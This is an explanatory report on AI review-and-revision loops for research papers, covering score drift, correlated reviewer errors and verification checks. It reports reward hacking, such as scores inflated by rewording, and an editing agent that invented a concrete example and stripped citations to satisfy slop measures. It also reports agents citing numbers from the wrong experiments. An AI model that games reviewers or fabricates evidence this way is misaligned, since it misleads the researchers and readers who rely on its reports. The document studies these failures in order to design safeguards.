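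Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, with human graders as the outside readers. They had a model revise 23 personal essays from college applications five times each. Before each revision, a second copy of the same model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback. Both copies followed a marking guide that covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Each copy could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations per essay and 92 series of drafts each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Then 23 people graded the drafts by the same guide. Three people graded each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same series.

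With GPT-3.5, the AI judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly, but the judge scored the revisions much higher than the humans did. In the last revision, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On everything else, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few.

One series shows how little it can take to raise a score. GPT-3.5 gave these scores to a student's essay about leading a school choral speaking team:

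| | Original | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first revision reworded the story without adding any events, yet the score for detail rose by three points. The second mainly added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third was identical to the second, but the score for detail fell by two points, so some of the change in scores was noise.

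The shared history seems to have contributed to the gap between the judge's scores and human scores. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each draft without showing it the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge had seen different numbers of earlier rounds. These results give some support to AppliedScientist's use of a reviewer with no memory. However, the effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later drafts earned rising scores from people too. Results from personal essays and 2023 models may not carry over to research papers by current agents.

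The clearest evidence for research papers comes from Baumann and colleagues' *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, in which AI reviewers' scores rose after models reworded 60 ICLR papers. The average rise was 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and AI reviewer. All three reviewers raised their scores more often than they lowered them. GPT models did all the rewriting, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits the evidence that models favour text like their own. The rewording also made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more alike on a measure of text similarity.

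A gain of 0.45 would lift a draft from 5.8 to 6.25, above the pass mark of 6 that Yang and colleagues use in ARIS. It is also close to the 0.5 points that AppliedScientist's ten fully reported papers gained on average over five rounds that included new experiments. The two studies used different reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of this size isn't enough on its own to show that the research improved. Baumann and colleagues tested a single rewrite, so their results don't show whether the effect grows with repetition. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested repeated rewriting, the gains shrank after the second pass.

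Reward hacking is easier to measure in code than in research papers, because researchers can run the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly optimised programs against a proxy test. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the proxy score improved but performance on the real task did not. Papers have no such task to run, so someone building a review loop could easily miss the same failure.

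Nguyen and Bagci, who cite Pan and colleagues' experiment, use review scores in ScientistCrew to help decide whether to keep or undo a revision, not to measure quality. That limit is sensible, but reward hacking can still mislead a loop that uses scores this way, because it would keep a reworded draft that scored higher. ScientistCrew reduces the risk by also requiring the revision to pass its other checks.

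### Serious faults drop out of the reviews

As a loop of review and revision fixes a paper's faults, later reviews should contain fewer serious criticisms. Criticisms can also decline because the process has degraded, with the author agent giving up on faults that remain or the reviewers no longer mentioning them.

ScientistCrew shows how a design that is reasonable for writing up a finished study can have this effect. One agent acts as an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews of a conference paper. It ranks the changes the draft needs, but lists only those possible without new experiments. If a criticism calls for an experiment, the revising agent narrows the claim instead. A weak experiment may then no longer attract criticism, even though the experiment is unchanged.

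Meanwhile, the reviewers still have a review to fill. Suppose a reviewer always makes ten criticisms and finds half of the errors in a draft, and the author agent fixes every real error it hears about without adding new ones:

| Round | Errors in the draft | Real errors reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

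The reviewer is as good at finding errors in the third round as in the first, but most of its criticisms are now wrong, and each unnecessary edit they prompt could introduce a new error. A real reviewer might instead pad its review with correct but trivial points, which do less harm but can still make the two errors that matter easy to miss.

AI reviews tend to have a fixed length. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Di Wu had ten AI reviewers with different viewpoints read each of 20 computer architecture papers. Each reviewer was meant to write five to ten comments, and every paper received between 89 and 98, whether a conference had accepted or rejected it. After the system merged similar comments, accepted papers had slightly fewer than rejected ones (an average of 26.9 against 30.1), but the difference was not statistically significant.

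Severity labels were not much more informative. One project went through four submissions before a conference accepted it, and the share of AI comments marked as major fell only from 43% to 39%. When an AI reviewer and a person raised the same problem but disagreed about its severity, the AI reviewer rated it more serious in 233 of 332 cases. AI reviewers may mark small points as major, so a builder who expects a degraded review to consist of points marked "minor" could miss the degradation.

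Criticisms that would suit almost any paper are another warning sign, because a reviewer can raise them in any round, however good the draft is. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and GPT's most common phrase appeared in its reviews of 13.3%. The most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

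Long lists of review comments make this worse. Heng Li describes an AI-generated list of more than 30 points on a single paper and imagines how authors would despair at having to answer each one. Authors at AAAI-26 also complained of nitpicking, but unlike them, an author agent in a loop often has to respond to every minor point, and it may do so by adding another caveat.

### Reviewers repeat what they have read

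A reviewer can also copy its criticisms from the limitations a paper discloses. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews repeat author-disclosed limitations more often than human reviews do. In a loop of review and revision, one reviewer can raise a doubt, the author agent can add it to the paper as a caveat, and the next reviewer can repeat the caveat as a criticism. The two reviews then seem to confirm each other, although the second reviewer may have checked nothing.

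The same work cites a finding that giving an AI reviewer a score changes the evidence its review presents. A reviewer that sees the previous round's score may therefore choose criticisms that justify that score.

Verdicts can spread between reviewers in the same way. When they do, the reviewers agree more with one another but no more with anyone outside the loop. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) looked for this in panels of up to eight models from different families. They compared the models with the human record on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences at four stages: independent review, author rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision.

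Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other people's scores did. But the panel of eight models was equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even together, the models missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

A standard formula shows why correlated errors matter so much. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of their scores is worth this many independent reviewers:

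*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.33 are equivalent to about 2.4 independent reviewers, and with a correlation of 0.24 they are equivalent to about 3.0. Adding more models barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. That limit is about three reviewers in the first case and four in the second. These correlations are only illustrative, since human reviewers' errors are not fully independent either.

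The models moved together through the rebuttal, discussion and decision stages, which did not correct their shared errors. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI adjudicators decide whether to accept papers based on either AI-written or human reviews. After reading AI reviews of one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended accepting it. A majority agreed with the rejection when they read the original human reviews instead. Newsroom America reports that all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews.

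Some of that gap is unsurprising because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews, so adjudicators who read them were more likely to reach the same result. The conference was also not always right, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees show. But a unanimous vote of nine adjudicators is weak evidence if they all read the same mistaken reviews.

Reviewers built on models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Replacing weak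 reviewers with stronger ones could therefore reduce the number of errors but leave the remaining ones shared.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, instructions against conformity and lists of weaknesses the panel had missed. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Qiu and Gill's evidence rule, which they wrote to prevent false consensus in code review, would be harder to apply to papers.

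Human reviewers also conform to one another. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of the ACL 2018 conference in which the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores was the main factor explaining score changes. It also cites an experiment with grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health, in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. Discussion can therefore produce a confident verdict that another group would not reach.

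Human reviews may be becoming a less reliable standard. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. The overlap rose even among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, though some of those reviewers may have used AI that the detector missed.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests that when a journal has two human reviewers, giving the AI's report to only one of them can be better than giving it to both, because the other still investigates independently. Someone building a review loop could likewise hide earlier reviews from some reviewer agents. Those agents then couldn't copy an earlier verdict, but they could still make the same mistake on their own.

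### The procedure breaks down

Reviews sometimes get worse because the agents stop following the review procedure. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, for example, the agents drifted from their review instructions over several days. The logs will show a planned review missing, or a reviewer agent suggesting wording instead of finding faults, but these problems may not be visible in the finished paper.

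One possible cause is that the original instructions become a tiny part of what an agent reads. If they take up 500 words and each round adds 2,000 words of drafts and comments, they make up 20% of the text after one round but only about 2% after ten. Pan and colleagues noted that the shared history grew like this in their essay experiment, and suspected that it led the author and judge to misread the marking guide in the same way. But they let each copy see at most three earlier rounds and kept telling it whether to edit or give feedback, so they did not test how quickly an agent forgets its role.

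Starting a fresh reviewer in every round avoids the problem of a long history for the reviewer, but not for the coordinating agent, which may fail to start the reviewer or give it incomplete instructions.

The reviewer can also change when its developer releases a new version, even if its instructions stay the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared successive versions in three product lines. Six of the eleven version changes lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 percentage points, and none raised it by more than 12. If the version changes partway through a loop, a sudden drop in score may only mean that the reviewer has become stricter. The newer version may be a better judge, but its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones unless it also scores the earlier drafts.

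### Do reviewers find fewer errors in later rounds?

There is evidence that scores can drift away from quality, but not that AI reviewers become worse at finding errors over successive rounds. Tests such as the one by Zubeldia and colleagues measure recall on papers that are not revised. None of the studies cited here plants known errors in a review loop and measures how many the reviewers find in each round.

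The closest evidence comes from Wu's study, which followed several projects through repeated conference submissions. The AI reviewers' recall of the human reviewers' concerns rose from 65% to 85% over four submissions of one project and from 57% to 75% over two submissions of another. In a third project it fell from 100% to 92%. These results don't show a general decline, but we can infer little from them about a reviewer that has spent ten rounds with the same author agent, because people revised these papers, the AI reviewers read each version afresh, and recall was measured against a different set of human reviews for each submission.

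Even a direct count of errors found per round could mislead, because the errors that survive a review are the ones the reviewer missed. Suppose a draft has ten errors and the reviewer can recognise only six of them. The reviewer's recall is 60% in the first round. If the author agent fixes those six, recall falls to zero in the second round, although the reviewer's ability has not changed.

A fair test would plant new errors of similar difficulty in each round's draft, then compare the recall of a reviewer that had followed the loop from the start with that of a fresh one. If recall fell for both, the drafts had probably become harder to review, perhaps because they were longer or full of caveats. If it fell only for the returning reviewer, the likely cause would be its exposure to earlier rounds.

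## Which checks hold when reviewers fail?

Someone running a review loop can test the reviewers regularly to catch a decline before it does much damage. They can also check the paper against its data, code and sources, which depends much less on a reviewer's opinion.

### Planting errors in every round

Planted errors can test a reviewer while a review loop is running. Before each round, a program copies the draft, puts known errors into the copy and has the reviewer read it. The author agent never receives the copy, so a planted error the reviewer misses can't end up in the paper.

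The errors should be of several kinds, because a reviewer may get worse at finding some kinds but not others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples. A speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 in the abstract but not in the results. A claim of statistical significance gains a p-value of 0.08, which would not count as significant in most fields. A method that performed about as well as earlier ones now beats them all. A study that kept its training and test data apart now uses the same data for both. A builder should also delete a few passages, as Litvak did, to test whether the reviewer notices omissions.

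In a small test, a reviewer can appear to get worse by chance. Suppose a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors in round one and three of ten in round five. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the reviewer had not changed. Of the 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 errors the reviewer caught, 33,052 split the catches at least as unevenly as seven and three. The two-sided p-value is about 0.18, which is too high to conclude that the reviewer got worse. With 20 errors per round and the same catch rates (14 and 6), it would be about 0.03.

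Twenty errors are too many for one draft, because a reviewer that makes ten criticisms can't report them all. The builder could instead make five copies with four errors each, the most that Zubeldia and colleagues put in one copy.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors measure recall, but they don't show how many real errors are left in a draft. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates this from the overlap between two reviewers. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the version for texts to the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose a draft contains *e* errors, and two reviewers find shares *p* and *q* of them. They then find about *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe* errors. If they work independently, both find about *c* = *pqe* of the same errors, so:

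*e* ≈ *ab* ÷ *c*

For example, suppose two reviewers find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so its 10 are probably about half of the total. The formula gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 errors in all. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. An overlap of five would imply seven unseen errors, and an overlap of seven would imply two. Klazar proved that the estimate becomes more reliable as the number of errors grows, but the proof assumes that the proofreaders work independently.

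AI reviewers share blind spots, which makes the estimate of total errors too low. The reviewers in the earlier example had recalls of 71% and 30% and a correlation of 0.27. In a draft with 100 errors, they would find about 74 between them, including 27 that both would find. The formula gives a total of 79, which suggests that five errors remain, but the real number is 26.

False alarms have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches twice. If three of the first reviewer's 12 errors and two of the second's 10 were false alarms, and the reviewers had no false alarms in common, the corrected estimate would be 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12 errors, only one of them unseen. Someone therefore has to remove the false alarms before using the formula.

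Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), and it tends to underestimate the number of defects there too. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that inspections don't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Even four AI reviewers may be too few, because their errors are more correlated than people's. After removing false alarms, a builder can treat a high estimate as a reason to continue the loop, but shouldn't treat a low one as a reason to stop.

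### Reviewing an unchanged draft

A third test is to have the reviewer score the same draft twice, with no memory of the first reading. The difference between the scores shows how much of any later improvement could be noise. In *PaperAnchor*'s tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was steadier than the smaller models, with an average difference of 2.0 points out of 100, compared with 3.8 for Sonnet 5.5.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, an average difference of 3.8 points means that about one comparison in 20 will differ by more than nine points by chance. A five-point rise between two single reviews from Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of progress. Averaging four reviews of each draft halves the nine-point threshold to a little under five.

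In the same study, Claude Haiku 5.5 revised papers through four rounds, keeping the best-scoring of three candidates in each round as long as the score did not fall. The papers' scores rose by about six points. But when the loop's reviewer and a held-out reviewer each read the first and last drafts three more times, neither found a reliable gain. Much of the apparent progress probably came from selecting drafts that had scored high by chance.

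A reviewer can give perfectly stable scores and still miss the same error every time, so this test can't replace planted errors.

### Recomputing the numbers

A record-grounded check can catch a wrong number even if every reviewer misses it. ScientistCrew, the writing system by Nguyen and Bagci, uses their PaperAnchor tool to tie each printed result to the raw data:

1. Before writing starts, a program records the state of every file in the project.
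2. For each number, an agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw results. It also states in one line what the recipe calculates.
3. The writing agent puts an invisible tag next to the number to link it to its recipe.
4. After each edit, a program reruns the recipe and rounds the result. The number passes only if the two match.
5. The recipe must read data files that nobody has changed since the start. It can't use prose notes, contain the printed number or do its own rounding.
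6. If the number fails, the program sends the agent the correct value and tells it not to change the recipe just to make the number pass.

In an example from PaperAnchor, a draft gives an accuracy of 84.8%, but the recipe returns 81.8421. The program reports both values, and the agent can correct the text immediately.

The timing of the check matters. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 wrong numbers in 24 papers, most of which made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a review.

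| How the check worked | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent chose to use it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the auditor's own |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with failing numbers | 0 | 19.9 |

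Making the check available to this writer had almost no effect, but running it automatically removed every planted error, even when the researchers told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. Removing the errors barely changed a fresh AI reviewer's scores, much as adding wrong numbers had barely lowered them in the earlier test.

This test favoured the tool, because each planted error replaced a number that already had a correct recipe. In a harder test, the tool checked numbers that agents had added on their own. People recomputed 122 of them and found 16 errors. The tool caught 14, but it also flagged 27 correct numbers. In both misses, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the paper reported 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct count was 12.

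### A real number from the wrong experiment

A simpler check would search the project's files for each number in the paper. This catches some invented results, but a matching value can come from the wrong experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the AI-written papers from *Into the Unknown*, most of which had failed its integrity check.

Of 211 reported results traced by hand, 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, the estimated share of such misattributed numbers was 81%. One paper gave a method's fidelity as 0.9992, but the value came from a competing baseline. Another reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was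 the time a step took, in seconds.

Checks that searched for matching values accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. ScientistCrew's recipes are safer because they specify the data behind each number, but a recipe that uses data from the wrong run will still pass, so someone has to compare the recipe's description with the sentence that reports the number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does part of this comparison automatically. It looks for words that appear both in the text around the printed number and in the labels around the stored one. It then repeats the search with slightly different values to see whether a wrong number would have matched just as well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also properly supported. The loop should therefore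 send an uncertified number to a person rather than treat it as false.

A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all of the supported results, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Of the 52 results that both the model and the checker accepted, 51 were supported.

Giving an AI judge access to the records doesn't make its verdict objective either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions that GPT-6 Astra had judged. Opus passed 12 on integrity, compared with Astra's six. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so Astra's preference for its own work probably doesn't fully explain their lead.

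### Checking claims and citations

ScientistCrew also checks the text around the numbers. A program fetches each reference from a bibliographic database, and an agent compares every citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract. Another agent lists the claims that the results support, with their evidence and limits, and the writers may use only those claims. Some rules need no judgment, such as the program's rule to reject a comparison labelled significant if its p-value isn't below 0.05.

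In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised eight false alarms, but the largest group of errors concerned page layout. A test with planted errors gives better evidence of how the checks handle scientific content. Nguyen and Bagci put five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims into a finished paper, and the auditing agents flagged all 11 in each of three runs. The agents raised only two false alarms on the unaltered sentences.

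In a hand audit of five finished papers, two people checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, in a paper by a single agent working without ScientistCrew. They also found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. ScientistCrew did no better than the single agent on the two tasks that both attempted. Each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew used about 90 times as many output tokens. The studies were small, so a single agent may have had little trouble reporting the numbers correctly.

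One of these sentences said that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers, but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor approved such sentences because it could link them to supported claims about logistic regression. Nguyen and Bagci then added a list of what each study had not tested, and the auditor caught four of the five sentences instead of three. They made this change after seeing these errors, so the gain may not carry over to other papers.

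### *Science or Slop?*

The same principle can decide which revisions to keep. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, define "scientific slop" as a breakdown in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper, even if each part looks plausible. They measure six signs of it:

- sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to
- sentences that largely repeat an earlier section
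- claims that come before the context that supports them
- citations that don't relate one earlier work to another
- diagrams of a method cluttered with results or explanation
- tables of results without a single concrete example

They paired 390 AI-written papers, from FARS and the Agents4Science conference, with human-written papers on similar subjects that leading venues had accepted. Their combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, and the first measure alone identified it in 90.5%. The best AI reviewer that read the full text identified it in 68.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

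The comparison is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it seems. Oh and colleagues tested only two, both running small or older models, and used the reviewers' quality ratings to guess which paper was AI-written. Many of the AI papers were also probably worse than the human ones, so the measures may partly detect weak papers. The measures also separated rejected from accepted ICLR papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025, including years before AI could write a paper.

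These measures would be an obvious target for an author agent to optimize. Oh and colleagues tried this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the detected problems, where they occurred and how to fix them. The scores fell, but some of the papers got worse. When told that a table wasn't mentioned elsewhere, the agent filled a conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures. It removed a repeated sentence along with its four citations. When a paper lacked a concrete example, it invented one about a falling rubber ball that was not in the manuscript or the project's records. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the prompt contained no score or target and told the agent not to fabricate anything.

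Their alternative, SciSlopHarness, uses the same editing model but checks every change. In each of up to three rounds, the editor receives the list of problems and proposes revisions. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compares every changed paragraph with the original paper, the experiment's output and the code. It keeps a change only if these records support every part of it, and otherwise restores the old paragraph. Paper Pilot's gated revision also ties edits to evidence, but a person approves them.

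To compare the methods, Oh and colleagues measured how far the revised papers were from the human average on each measure and added up the six distances:

| Revision method | Total distance from human papers |
|---|---|
| None (original AI papers) | 1.780 |
| Prompting directly on the measures | 2.307 |
| Claude Code with a general request to improve the paper | 1.395 |
| SciSlopHarness | 0.519 |

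Prompting the agent on the measures made it overshoot the human average, which left the papers further from that average than they were at the start. The harness brought them 63% closer to it than Claude Code, the best of the other methods. Some of that lead came from unequal conditions, since only the harness could edit images and it received half credit for stating that a paper had no concrete example. Without those two measures, its papers were still 59% closer.

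In another test, removing the check on each edit moved the papers even closer to the human average, but in 23% of rounds the editor broke a rule such as keeping every cited work and reported number. With the full harness, it never did. Judged by the measures alone, the less careful process would have looked better. Oh and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers, so the results show fewer signs of slop and better-preserved evidence, but not necessarily better research.

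### What the records cannot show

A record check starts from something in the paper, so it is poorly suited to finding omissions. If a study never included a control group, there is no number to recompute. Selective reporting is also hard to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Each reported number could still match its file. A program could catch some omissions by comparing the paper with the original plan and a log of every run, but it can't detect whether the plan left out an important experiment.

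The records can also be wrong. In The AI Scientist's workshop paper, more than half of the test problems also appeared in the training data. The paper would have passed a check that recomputed its accuracy from the results file, because the fault was in the experiment. Even with sound data, an author can draw the wrong conclusion about what caused a result.

A record check also can't show whether a question was worth asking. ScientistCrew wrote an eight-page computer vision paper in which all 926 tagged numbers passed the check. The proposed method improved on a simpler one by less than a point, and the gain disappeared after a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper reported this, but its abstract omitted the study's clearest finding. Its AI reviewers gave it 3.25 out of 10.

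### Where an expert's hours are best spent

These limits suggest a division of work:

| Fault | Main check | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions and faulty equations | Several different reviewer agents | Deciding disputed criticisms |
| Wrong numbers and invented references | Programs that use the data and bibliographic records | Checking what the programs can't trace |
| Claims broader than the evidence | An agent with a list of what the study did not test | Reading the abstract and conclusions |
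| Missing experiments, wrong interpretations and poor questions | An expert | Most of the work |

The best time for an expert to get involved is before the loop starts, when the question and the plan are still easy to change. In the shadow evaluations, for example, an expert could have questioned the choice of personality traits before the agent built a paper around them.

Once there are results, the expert should check that the comparison in the main experiment tests the paper's main claim, look for other explanations, and read the code that separates the training data from the test data. This is a better use of time than reading every line of the paper. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker processed contained an average of 147 numerical claims each. If the checker certified a quarter of them, checking the rest by hand at two minutes each would take nearly four hours per paper.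 It makes more sense to check only the uncertified numbers that the conclusions depend on.

An AI model can help an expert who suspects a fault to prove it. After Toda pointed ChatGPT Pro to the faulty step in Tirole's proof and asked a few more questions, it worked out a counterexample.
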